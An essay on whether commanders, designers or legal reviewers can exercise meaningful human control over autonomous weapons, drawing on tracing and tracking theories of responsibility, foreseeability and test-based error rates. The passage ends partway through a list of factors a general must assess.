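# Can commanders, designers or weapons legal reviewers provide meaningful human control over autonomous weapons?

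## What does the tracing condition require, and why look beyond the operator?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The United States Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross both define it in nearly those words. The US Navy brought one such weapon, the radar-guided Phalanx gun, into service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. The Phalanx searches for incoming missiles and aircraft, tracks them, fires and checks whether it has hit, with no input from its operator during the engagement. So far, militaries have mostly used such systems against targets that are military by nature, in places with few civilians. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) expects advances in machine learning and sensors to widen the range of both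 targets and places.

A person gives even a highly autonomous weapon a target profile, such as enemy vehicles with certain features, and the weapon searches an area for objects that match. When somebody switches it on, nobody has yet decided which vehicle it will hit or knows what will be beside that vehicle at the time. Nearly 130 countries agreed on a definition of these weapons in September 2026, as Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. In a session transcribed by the United Nations, the chair of the expert group that drafted the definition explained that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what it was designed to do. A weapon falls within the definition if it receives only a class of targets and determines which objects to engage. The chair contrasted this with an attack on a particular formation that the attackers have chosen themselves.

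### Where the phrase comes from

"Meaningful human control" began as a demand by campaigners. In 2013 the British government was promising that its weapons would always remain under human control. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by the British campaign group Article 36, argued that this meant very little, because some person always sets some parameters of a mission. British military doctrine at the time even held that an unmanned aircraft firing based on its own sensors could be entirely legal, provided its control system properly assessed the rules of war. The group asked for meaningful control over individual attacks. Operators and planners would need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. A human operator would have to start the attack with a positive action, and the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack would have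 to be accountable for the outcome.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, base the concept on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second is that a person who merely presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, without clearly understanding what is going on, does not provide meaningful control.

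*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, observed that speakers were using the phrase "meaningful human control" without saying whether they meant control over the weapon, certain of its functions, or each attack. Some took it to require a person behind every decision to strike, while others thought careful design and reliable functioning could provide enough control. Diplomats have not settled the matter since. Their draft of December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), a review conference in November 2026 closed without deciding whether any future rules will bind states.

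### Guidance control and tracking

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply the missing theory by drawing on the philosophy of free will. They started from the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued in 1998 that a person can be responsible for an action even if it has a full causal explanation, so long as the person has "guidance control" over it. Guidance control depends on the mechanism that leads to the action, meaning the process by which the person comes to decide and act.

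That mechanism has to be moderately responsive to reasons. Across a fairly wide range of circumstances, a person acting from it must be able to recognise strong reasons to act or hold back, and to act on those reasons. Someone with agoraphobia who sees an injured stranger in the street may fully accept that she ought to help and still be unable to leave the house. She has an excuse because she can recognise the reason to help but cannot act on it.

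The mechanism must also be the agent's own, which for Fischer and Ravizza means that she has at some point taken responsibility for it. She must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may react to her morally because of those effects, and she must hold both views on suitable evidence. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that she has left it to chance, so she cannot blame the coin afterwards. A brainwashed person's behaviour may respond very well to reasons, but the mechanism is not his own because the reasons are somebody else's.

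Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the mechanism. If a commander acts through sensors, software and a missile, all of these belong to the process by which the commander's decision takes effect, and we can ask whether the whole mechanism meets Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions.

The first becomes the tracking condition, which requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. This sense of "respond" comes from Robert Nozick, who held that a belief amounts to knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Suppose children may be present at a target. A system that tracks this fact will register children if and only if they are there, and will change its behaviour if their presence gives the humans a reason to call off the strike. Good results alone do not prove tracking. One image classifier was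 very successful at separating wolves from huskies, but researchers found that it was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Tracking requires human reasons, but these might belong to designers or legislators as well as to the people who use the weapon. It also does not guarantee decent conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control and that the commander is plainly guilty. Veluwenkamp (2022) objects that a system should track normative reasons, the facts that count for or against an action, and not simply whatever motivates someone. On that reading, it is hard to see how the guilty commander's weapon could satisfy the tracking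 condition.

### The tracing condition

Moral philosophers used the idea of tracing well before anyone applied it to machines. A drunk driver who causes a crash may be unable to steer or judge distances at the time. He is still responsible, because his responsibility traces back to his earlier choice to drink, when he knew that he would drive and that this could end in an accident. If somebody had slipped a drug into his tea, he would not be responsible, because his impairment would not trace back to a choice he knew was dangerous.

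The driver is one person at two moments, but a weapon involves many people, along with machines that do part of the work. An example from van den Hoven's earlier writing extends the idea to such cases. Modern airliners have collision avoidance systems that swerve out of danger faster than a human could. In a split-second emergency the pilot defers to the system by default, although he can override it. Van den Hoven places the pilot's responsibility mainly before the flight. The pilot ought to check, or have others check, that the cockpit will allow him to do what he may have to do. If he neglects this and is then locked into a system that prevents him from avoiding a collision, his responsibility traces back to the neglect. But his checks depend on engineers, inspectors, mechanics and administrative staff, and if one of them has failed through no fault of the pilot's, responsibility traces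 to that person instead. Designers therefore have a duty to build the system so that its users can carry out such checks without undue difficulty.

Out of these materials comes the second requirement. A system is under meaningful human control only if there is "at least one human agent in the design history or use context" who satisfies both of the following:

- (a) the person understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world (the knowledge part);
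- (b) the same person understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may rightly react to them morally, by blaming them for instance, because of those effects and because of the role they hold (the ownership part).

The same person must meet both parts of the tracing condition at the same time, so a programmer's knowledge and a commander's sense of duty do not together amount to control. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a weapon that meets it may still fail the tracking condition.

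The phrase "in a position to understand" is harder to interpret, because it can be read leniently or strictly. On a literal, lenient reading, an officer who never opened the test reports on her desk was still in a position to understand. Yet when Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the ownership part to commanders, they write that control may be absent if commanders "do not perceive the ownership" of what the system does, and Veluwenkamp restates the condition as requiring that the person be "adequately aware" of their role and responsibility. Both wordings require the person to actually be aware. The lenient reading suits assigning blame after the event, since negligence is no excuse. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say they care chiefly about prevention, which calls for the strict reading. They want people along the chain who are able and motivated to stop a bad outcome before it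 happens, and giving an officer reports she doesn't read does nothing to ensure that.

The text allows many kinds of people to fill the role. It mentions those involved in designing, programming, operating and deploying the system, and a few lines later "a designer, a controller, a user, etc." They don't have to be near the weapon, or even in the armed forces. A lawyer who reviews a weapon does none of the four listed activities, so the case for counting legal reviewers rests on the "etc." and on the inspectors in the pilot's story. That seems enough to consider them as candidates.

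### The operator's predicament

The operator, who supervises or triggers the weapon during an engagement, is the obvious candidate for exercising control. Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell, two critics of autonomous weapons, hold that control requires that, shortly before each individual attack, a human decides to begin it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue instead that closeness in time or space is neither necessary nor sufficient for control in the morally relevant sense.

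An operator may have only a few seconds to veto a strike that the system has proposed. Her screen shows a moving object and a label. If it gives her no way to assess whether the label is right, she cannot judge when to step in, and Veluwenkamp holds that she must know this before anyone can appropriately hold her responsible for stepping in or not. The tracing condition does not rule out operators as a class, and long training may have taught her a good deal about the system in general. But general knowledge is of limited use if she cannot apply it in the time she has. UNIDIR warned that between opponents with similar technology this time may shrink to nothing, because the machines make decisions faster than any human can follow.

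The operator may also fail the ownership part of the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite research suggesting that people who depend on computers for their decisions can come to feel less responsible for the results. An operator with standing instructions to trust the system could sincerely attribute a strike to the system, or to whoever sent it there.

An army could declare the operator responsible, and some forms of legal liability need little more than a causal link between a person and a harm. But criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and a conviction without them would be unfair as well as difficult to obtain. The operator's incapacity comes from the speed of the weapon and the design of her post, both of which other people chose, so she is more like a driver whose tea someone drugged than a drunk driver, who caused his own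 incapacity.

If neither the operator nor anyone else meets the conditions of responsibility for a harm, but it seems someone should answer for it, there is a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias described this problem for learning machines in 2004, and Robert Sparrow used it to argue against autonomous weapons in 2007. In Veluwenkamp's summary, Sparrow argued that the law of war requires that someone can always justly be held responsible for deaths in war, that autonomous weapons break this requirement, and that armies should therefore not use them. Other philosophers deny that such gaps exist. Veluwenkamp replies that control would matter even without them, since it should at least ensure that responsibility falls on the right person.

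### Three people who decide earlier

Tracing offers a way to resist Sparrow's conclusion, if somebody who acted before the engagement satisfies both parts. There are three main candidates.

Designers do their work first, often long before any particular war. They specify, train, program and test the system, so they decide what its sensors can detect, which examples its software learns from and what the operator will see on the screen.

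Legal reviewers decide whether international law would forbid using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. They may also set conditions on its use, such as permitted terrain, weather or types of target. Under the GGE on LAWS draft, reviews would take place during the study, development, acquisition or adoption of a weapon, and again whenever a modification significantly affects how the system identifies, selects and engages targets.

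The commander decides last, once there is a specific mission and location. She chooses whether to deploy the weapon and limits what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders currently satisfy either part of the tracing condition, though they leave open that better training and institutions could change this.

All three work under international humanitarian law, the body of rules that governs conduct in war. The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible steps to spare civilians, including doing everything feasible to verify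 that the target is a military objective.

The duty to verify targets appears in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 of the same treaty requires states to review the legality of new weapons. The campaign group that coined "meaningful human control" is also called Article 36. The two are easy to confuse, especially because the group's paper *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) is about how states could strengthen their weapon reviews. "Article 36 review" always refers to the legal procedure.

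No commander, designer or legal reviewer has a complete view of how an autonomous weapon will behave and what effects it will have. UNIDIR pointed out that a system that behaves predictably for its designer may produce results in the field that a commander could not foresee. Even an action that everyone predicted can have a surprising outcome, because the outcome also depends on the specific place and the people there.

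## How much must a person foresee to count as understanding the weapon?

The knowledge part of the tracing condition requires a person to understand the weapon's "possible effects" but sets no threshold for how much they must understand. It could be read as requiring almost nothing, since anyone who has heard of autonomous weapons knows that one might kill the wrong person, or as requiring a complete list of everything the weapon might do anywhere, which nobody could write. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that the tracking condition may need a threshold for how reliably the machine responds to the facts, but they don't propose one for how well the human understands the machine.

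Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, asks whether a person needs expert knowledge of a system's inner logic or only needs to know how it typically behaves. According to Kozlovski, the framework is deliberately vague so that people can adapt it to very different kinds of system. That is reasonable for a general theory, but nobody can judge whether a particular commander, designer or legal reviewer understands a weapon well enough without specifying how much understanding is required.

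### Kinds of error and particular errors

Philosophers usually hold that a person is responsible for an action only if she had enough control over it and was in an adequate state of mind about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) calls the second requirement the epistemic condition, and the knowledge part of meaningful human control is a version of it. How much she must know depends on whether she needs foresight of kind or foresight of instance. Foresight of kind means knowing that a type of error will happen at some rate, for instance that a weapon will occasionally mistake a bus for a troop carrier. Foresight of instance means knowing that the weapon will hit a particular bus at a particular place and time.

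The users of an autonomous weapon normally cannot foresee each particular strike, even when the weapon works perfectly, because it relies on target profiles. In June 2026 the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* stated that users likely will not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to limit the target types of all others, as well as the area, duration and scale of their use. Because it would not ban these other weapons, it accepts that a user can have enough control over a weapon without knowing each target beforehand.

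Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote two reports on the subject for UNIDIR, said in 2021 that the failure modes of autonomous systems are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". A failure can be both inevitable and unforeseeable if we know some failure will happen but cannot predict which one. He calls such failures "known unknowns".

Moral responsibility ordinarily requires a person to foresee only the kind of harm he might cause, not the particular instance. A drunk driver does not know whom he will hit or where, and nobody accepts this as an excuse. If responsibility required foreseeing the particular harm, we would have to excuse nearly everyone who causes an accident through carelessness. Someone who foresees a particular death and goes ahead anyway has knowingly killed that person, which is different and usually worse.

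### Vargas's objection

The drunk driver is an easy case because everybody knows what alcohol does to driving. In *The Trouble with Tracing*, Vargas (2005) argued that in many other cases the earlier self could not have foreseen the later outcome. His best-known example is Jeff, who at fifteen decides that girls like jerks and sets about becoming one, with complete success. Decades later, as a middle manager, he has to lay off a group of long-serving employees, and he does it rudely and without thought for their feelings.

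Vargas expects us to agree that Jeff is responsible for how he treated the staff he dismissed. He also supposes that Jeff's character is so fixed by then that he can't control his manner, so his responsibility must trace back to the decision he made at fifteen. But no fifteen-year-old could reasonably foresee how he would one day dismiss staff at a company he had never heard of. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, revise what we require people to have known, or accept that people are responsible less often than we think.

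Fischer and Tognazzini (2009), in *The Truth about Tracing*, reply that whether Jeff could have foreseen the outcome depends on how we describe it. He could not have foreseen that he would dismiss those employees on that day in that manner, or even that he would dismiss anyone. But he could have foreseen that he would treat some people badly at some point because he had become a jerk, and they think this is enough. They say something similar about Ruben, another of Vargas's characters. Ruben comes home from a football game after a few beers, throws his small niece in the air as he always does, and fails to catch her. He could have foreseen that he might drop her, even though he could not have foreseen that he would do so this time.

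A strike on the wrong target allows the same choice of descriptions:

- The weapon destroys this family's white van at this crossroads on Tuesday.
- The weapon destroys a civilian van somewhere in the district, because vans with pipes on the roof resemble rocket launchers to its sensors.
- The weapon destroys something that it should have spared.

Nobody could have foreseen the strike on the white van under its most detailed description, and by Fischer and Tognazzini's reasoning nobody needed to. The vaguest description has the opposite problem, because every minister and taxpayer could have foreseen the strike under it. *Reasonable Foreseeability and Blameless Ignorance*, by Daniel Miller, retells a case by the philosopher Holly Smith which suggests that a description can be too vague. A secretary reads a spy novel instead of surveying her colleagues' blood types for her boss's daughter's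 school project. A colleague then has an accident and dies because the paramedics do not know his blood type. The secretary could have foreseen that neglecting her work might have some bad result, yet it seems unfair to blame her for the death. The description has to include at least the type of harm and some idea of how it comes about.

The description about vans with pipes on the roof is the useful one for control. Somebody who knows about this weakness can keep the weapon away from building sites or tell the designers to correct it, whereas somebody who knows only that something may go wrong can call off the mission or go ahead and hope that nothing does. Since Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the tracing condition to prevent bad outcomes, a sensible threshold is knowing the main kinds of error, the circumstances that cause them, and roughly how often they occur.

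Philosophers also disagree about whether she must actually foresee these things or merely be able to. Fischer and Tognazzini require only that the outcome be reasonably foreseeable, which resembles the tracing condition's phrase "in a position to understand". Daniel Miller objects that a person can do everything she ought to do to inform herself and still fail to foresee what she was able to foresee. Her ignorance is then blameless, and most philosophers think that blameless ignorance excuses. He concludes that those who hold this view should require actual foresight.

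That stricter requirement does not excuse lazy people. In one of Daniel Miller's examples, a doctor knows that medical records often mention allergies but chooses not to read a patient's records, and prescribes a medicine that causes a harmful allergic reaction. The doctor did not foresee this reaction, but he did foresee the type of risk when he ignored the records. The same is true of an officer who knows what test reports usually contain but leaves them unread.

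Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, doubts that coarse descriptions solve the whole problem. Jeff made a definite decision to become a certain sort of person, but many people become what they are through years of small choices, none of which looked risky at the time. Shabo suggests we might exempt such cases from the foreseeability requirement. A long weapons programme can resemble them, since a dangerous weakness may result from hundreds of minor choices about sensors and training data. The exemption might let us still blame somebody, but it does not establish control, because people cannot act to prevent an error that none of them foresaw.

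### What a clean test record allows a person to foresee

Testing is the obvious way to learn how often a weapon errs. In an invented example, a weapon completes 300 test engagements without a wrongful strike, meaning a strike on a person or object that it should have spared. This result does not prove that the weapon never makes such mistakes.

Suppose a weapon's true rate of wrongful strikes is *p* per engagement. The chance of 300 engagements in a row without a wrongful strike is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. If *p* is 1%, this is about 5%, and if *p* is higher, the chance is even lower. Testers who see no wrongful strikes in 300 engagements can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. Medical researchers use a shortcut for this calculation when a trial finds no cases of a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains that if there are no events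 among *n* participants, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is 3/*n*. Here that is 3/300, or 1%.

Suppose an army uses the weapon in 200 engagements. At a rate of 1%, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, and on average there would be two. The 1% is an upper bound, so the real rate may be much lower. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance falls to about 18%. But the 300 clean tests are compatible with both rates, and a careful reader has to plan for the worse one. To show with the same confidence that the chance is below 5%, the testers would need about 11,700 clean test engagements, or nearly sixty for every engagement the army plans.

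A person who understands these figures has a fairly demanding form of foresight of kind. She cannot predict which engagement will go wrong, but she can say how confident she is that the rate of wrongful strikes is below a certain level, and how many such strikes that level would imply over a whole campaign. Someone who has only heard that the weapon passed all 300 tests is likely to expect no wrongful strikes.

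The medical guide also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. This matters just as much on a test range. If nothing on the range looks like a civilian or a civilian vehicle, the weapon cannot strike one, and 300 clean engagements don't show how well it can tell civilians from soldiers.

### When the field differs from the tests

The 1% bound holds only if engagements in the field resemble those in the tests. The weapon might never err in the desert, where the army tested it, but err one time in five in snow. Its test record would then show no errors, yet ten engagements in snow would carry an 89% chance of at least one wrongful strike. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, expects AI-enabled weapons to have the same reliability problems as self-driving cars, including poor handling of uncertainty and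 latent failure modes, which are weaknesses that stay hidden until the right circumstances expose them. The weapon's weakness in snow is a latent failure mode that more desert tests would not expose.

An enemy makes a weapon harder to predict, because he deliberately looks for its weaknesses. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describes a soldier in a tank who relies on a data feed that is usually reliable. The enemy secretly replaces it with a false one showing civilians in front of her target. By coincidence there really are civilians there, so her belief is true, and the feed's good record justifies it. But she does not know that they are there, because she would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty. A sensor's past accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy once somebody is tampering with it. Error rates from tests are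 a poor guide too, since an enemy who finds a trick that works can repeat it, and a weapon that erred in fewer than 1% of its tests might then err almost every time.

Other machines can also cause surprises. A weapon that performs well alone may behave differently when it receives data from another system, or when another weapon's explosions fill the area with smoke and heat. Ten types of system make 45 possible pairs. Testers would also have to examine larger combinations, and they cannot bring the enemy's newest systems to the test range.

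The step from 1% per engagement to 87% over 200 engagements also assumes that errors are independent. But copies of a weapon that run the same software share the same weaknesses. If one mistakes a local type of bus for a troop carrier, the others probably will too. At the same average error rate, these shared weaknesses make a campaign with no wrongful strikes more likely, but they also cause errors to cluster when they occur.

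Some AI systems are non-deterministic, so the same input can produce different outputs. Cummings considers generative AI highly unsuitable for weapons partly for this reason, and the ICRC warns that such systems add greatly to unpredictability. Testers can measure an error rate by repeating each scenario many times, but a single success does not show that the weapon will succeed again in the same situation.

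### Reliability and predictability

Reliability and predictability are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A system is reliable to the extent that it consistently does what its designers built it to do. Its effects in a given place are predictable to the extent that a person can foresee them.

An anti-radiation missile can work exactly as its designers intended and still hit a civilian target. It locks on to and destroys the strongest radio source within its field of search, and it generally cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. Wood's *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* says these missiles "predictably misbehave" when fired into an area that contains both. A user can predict the bad result only if they know where the civilian transmitters are.

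Wallach (2016), in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, argued that traditional engineering standards of reliability were no longer enough for machines with growing autonomy and the ability to learn. He treated predictability as a matter of degree that could in theory be expressed as a probability. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020) said it was still unclear what it meant for a military AI system to be predictable, or how to measure and enforce a suitable threshold. Later work has paid more attention to the people involved. Puscas (2023), in *AI and International Security*, warns that people who misunderstand a system's boundaries will rely on it too much or too little.

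Wood goes further and argues that nobody can assess reliability apart from the user and the context. Even the chance that a rifle will jam varies between a laboratory, a forest and a sandy desert, and it depends on who is holding the rifle, since a trained marine will keep the sand out. Wood adds that a system must be predictable to count as reliable, and that predictability depends on who is predicting, just as a dog's behaviour may be obvious to its owner and baffling to a stranger. So no single reliability score can hold for every user, and we should ask whether a weapon is reliable for a certain task in the hands of a certain person.

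This fits the tracing condition well, since that condition also concerns what a particular person understands. Recording a figure of 1% in a file does not mean that anyone understands it. But Wood's examples draw on long experience. Marines have fired rifles in deserts for generations, and the owner has lived with the dog. When an army deploys new software in an unfamiliar city, nobody has comparable experience, however competent the user.

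Experience also helps with Kozlovski's question about inner logic. Wood points out that combat dogs are opaque but can still be highly reliable, and their handlers manage without knowing any neuroscience. Knowing a weapon's typical behaviour may likewise be enough when it operates in thoroughly tested conditions. In new conditions, a person needs some reason to think its earlier successes will continue, so she must know something about what produced them. The classifier that separated wolves from huskies by the snow in the background had an excellent record, and only someone who understood how it worked would have expected it to mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* asks whether acceptable test results can suffice when no one can explain a system's outcomes. A person can use such results to predict what the system will do in similar conditions,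 but not to work out which differences in conditions would change its behaviour.

### Knowing that one does not know

Perhaps it is enough to know that a weapon is unpredictable. Seumas Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, argues that unpredictability need not create a responsibility gap. If commanders or politicians deployed a weapon when they knew, or should have known, that its results would be unpredictable and possibly disastrous, they are morally responsible for the unjust harm it causes. Suppose the weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for an enemy one and destroys it before anyone can intervene. For the people who deployed it, the weapon's unpredictability is no excuse, because they knew about it when they deployed the weapon. Miller also holds that designers, manufacturers and operators share in a collective responsibility.

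The example of the person who tosses a coin may support him less than it seems to. She cannot blame the coin, but she knows both possible results and the odds of each, while someone who deploys a weapon knowing only that it is unpredictable may not know the possible results or their odds.

The words "should have known" also raise a difficulty, because even a diligent person would miss some weaknesses, and if blameless ignorance excuses, she has an excuse for the harm they cause. Holland Michel's Popular Science article *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* questions the easy assurance that humans should always be accountable when complex systems have unknown points of failure. Seumas Miller can reply that a person may be aware of a general danger without knowing its source. This reply is good where the general danger is serious and she has no adequate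 reason to run the risk, but weaker where she has tested the weapon thoroughly and confined it to a remote battlefield.

Even where Seumas Miller is right about responsibility, the knowledge part of the tracing condition may not be met. If it were enough for people to know that they don't understand a weapon, an army could meet that part for any weapon by having an officer sign a statement that nobody understands it. This would be easier to do for an untested weapon than for one with thousands of test results, but a condition that requires understanding cannot be one that people meet by understanding less.

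Seumas Miller treats control as a matter of degree and accepts that unpredictability can reduce it. He thinks whether the reduction is acceptable depends on factors such as whether the weapon can keep learning during a mission, how much force it carries, how far it can travel, how near civilians are, and what is at stake in the war. His argument from known unpredictability therefore shows whom to hold responsible, but not how much control that person had.

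The argument most clearly establishes recklessness, in the everyday sense of consciously taking a serious risk without a good enough reason; criminal courts have their own definitions. According to Flummer's *In Defense of Tracing*, the philosopher Matt King thinks recklessness or negligence can fully explain responsibility in the cases for which others invoke tracing. If King is right, the wrong lies in the decision to take the risk, and we can blame a person for that decision without showing that she understood what would result. Blame would then be easier to justify, but it would also be poor evidence of control.

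Knowing what one does not know can still contribute to understanding if it is specific enough to act on. Suppose an officer knows her weapon's error rate in open desert by day, and knows that nobody has tested it in towns or snow. If she uses it only in open desert by day, that knowledge helps her avoid situations where she could not predict what it would do. If she sends it into a town, she may be easier to blame than an officer who did not know about the gap in testing, but she understands what the weapon will do there no better than he does.

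## Can the commander who deploys the weapon meet the condition?

The commander decides last, so she knows things that designers and legal reviewers cannot. An engineer who writes software for a radar-hunting drone cannot know which valley it will search five years later. The commander knows the valley, the season, what equipment the enemy has brought and, if her intelligence is good, where the villages are. She can also decide not to launch. If understanding a weapon means knowing its main kinds of error, what causes them and roughly how often they occur, nobody is better placed than the commander to check whether those causes are present where the weapon will be used.

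### What a commander settles before launch

NATO's procedure for planned attacks, which it calls deliberate targeting, narrows a large pool of possible targets to the few that its forces will strike. In Sari's account it runs roughly as follows:

1. Political leaders decide which sets of targets the military may consider. The commander then issues guidance, and standards specify how accurately sensors must locate a target, how large it must be and whether it may be moving.
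2. Staff look for candidates and build a file of intelligence on each, with advice from lawyers.
3. Analysts check whether that intelligence is accurate and up to date.
4. A formal review decides whether each candidate is a lawful military objective and whether attacking it would respect the rules of engagement. Some candidates go on a restricted list or a no-strike list instead.
5. Planners match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians. The joint force commander approves a list in order of priority, which serves as an order to the forces below.
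6. Immediately before the attack, the people carrying it out confirm that the object in front of them is the one on the list.

Some targets appear too late for the full planning process. A faster procedure then shortens the steps, and a commander with the authority to engage approves an attack on an object that sensors have just found. So "the commander" may be more than one officer, since one may approve the plan and another may launch the weapon.

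An autonomous weapon changes what these officers approve. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, flies to an area chosen in advance and can circle there for two and a half hours, searching for radar signals. It compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting before impact. Before launch, people have decided that such radars are lawful targets, which signals identify them and how close a match must be. The commander decides where and when the drone will search. But she cannot confirm the particular radar, because nobody has found it yet, so the drone performs the last step of the procedure.

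The commander's limits can still reduce the risk considerably. In the earlier example, 300 clean tests were compatible with an error rate of 1%, and at that rate the chance of at least one wrongful strike over 200 engagements was 87%. If the commander limits a mission to five engagements, the chance for that mission is just under 5%. But forty such missions add up to 200 engagements, so whoever runs the whole campaign still faces an 87% chance.

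### Is following the procedure enough?

Mark Roorda argued in 2015 that NATO's targeting procedure can keep an autonomous weapon under human control even if no operator takes part at the moment of attack. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present his argument, commanders who follow the procedure properly will use the weapon only where it can behave as they intend. If they use it anywhere else, its behaviour traces back to their conscious and culpable decision. On this argument, the weapon is under control in both cases and there is no responsibility gap.

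Roorda's argument does not account for a commander who follows every step and chooses an area that looks suitable on all the evidence, but whose weapon fails because of a weakness that nobody has discovered. The weapon has not behaved as she intended, yet she has made no culpable decision.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control a weapon from a distance, and that settled rules and roles help make it fair to blame someone. But they object that he seems to assume current practices will be enough for any future weapon. A commander may not understand a weapon even if an official procedure requires her to.

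Merel Ekelhof has also urged people to look at how armed forces actually choose targets. In her account, which Sari cites, many people usually share the work of complying with targeting law, so one person's decision does not settle whether an attack complies. This is more realistic than picturing an officer who decides alone, and it suggests that a commander can draw on what many other people know. But the tracing condition still requires at least one person who has both the understanding and the sense of ownership, and even a well-staffed headquarters might not have one.

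Ekelhof also observes that "the law and the procedure are not the same". Staff may formally identify a target from a single intelligence source that does not show whether the target is lawful. A commander could therefore receive a completed checklist and still lack this essential information.

### Control over a risk

*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich 2019) offers a different defence of the commander's responsibility. Himmelreich imagines a commander who orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have signalled that they want to surrender, because it misclassified them as legitimate targets. Writers such as Sparrow and Matthias conclude that the commander cannot be responsible, because she did not control the drone's decision. Himmelreich accepts that responsibility requires control but argues that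 she did control something relevant.

On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order she can give such that:

- if she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Suppose a commander orders a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time. She controls whether the bombing happens, even though she does not carry it out. If she instead sends a drone on patrol, she does not control whether it bombs a particular column, since in similar situations it might have bombed something else or nothing. But she does control a more abstract outcome, in which the drone is on patrol and bombs either some target or none. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome.

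Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who has two victims at his mercy and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer does not control which victim dies, but nobody would excuse him. Since the commander presumably means well, Himmelreich adds a second case, in which the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that the attempt is risky, and both the climber and a ranger die. The head may deserve no blame, but he must still answer for his decision to take the risk. Himmelreich thinks the drone's commander is responsible in at least this sense. Strictly speaking, he holds her responsible for imposing a risk, not for the bombing of that column.

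This is a good reply to the claim that the commander controlled nothing, but this kind of control involves very little foresight. "Some target is bombed or no target is bombed" rules out nothing, so her order ensures only that the drone is on patrol. A commander who has studied the drone for a year controls that outcome no better than one who has never asked how often it makes mistakes.

Himmelreich sets the question of knowledge aside for most of his paper, but near the end he thinks commanders probably do have enough foresight, because anyone can see that mistakes might happen. He adds that the standard of knowledge rises with the stakes and with a person's role, and that armies will test their weapons and tell commanders how likely a malfunction is. Knowing that mistakes might happen is too vague to help, as the case of the white van showed. Test results could give the commander much better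 foresight, but only if she understands them and the test conditions resemble those in the region where she is sending the drone.

His definition becomes more useful when the commander sets limits. Suppose the drone carries two missiles, cannot fire outside one valley and shuts down at noon. If these limits work, her order ensures that the drone will hit at most two things, both in the valley and before noon. If she also knows what is in the valley, she can foresee most of what might go wrong.

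Soldiers trying to surrender would remain a problem even there. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) points out that there is no single agreed way to surrender. Some states take a white flag to mean surrender, and others only a wish to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier laying down his rifle may look much like one about to raise it. A commander who knows this can foresee the kind of error in Himmelreich's case and its cause, so she meets the knowledge part of the condition for that error. That knowledge also gives her a strong reason not to send the drone after soldiers.

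### What a general would have to assess

Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, expects autonomous weapons to make heavy new demands on generals. Before deploying one, he says, a general must consider:

- the weapon's range, accuracy and explosive power compared with those of human-operated weapons, and whether civilians may be in the area;
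- whether it can comply with international humanitarian law in that particular battlespace;
- whether the mission or the conditions call for closer human supervision;
- whether the general or her staff could deactivate it immediately;
- how robust its software is, and especially whether the enemy could tamper with it or take it over;
- how much technical, operational and legal training its operators have had.

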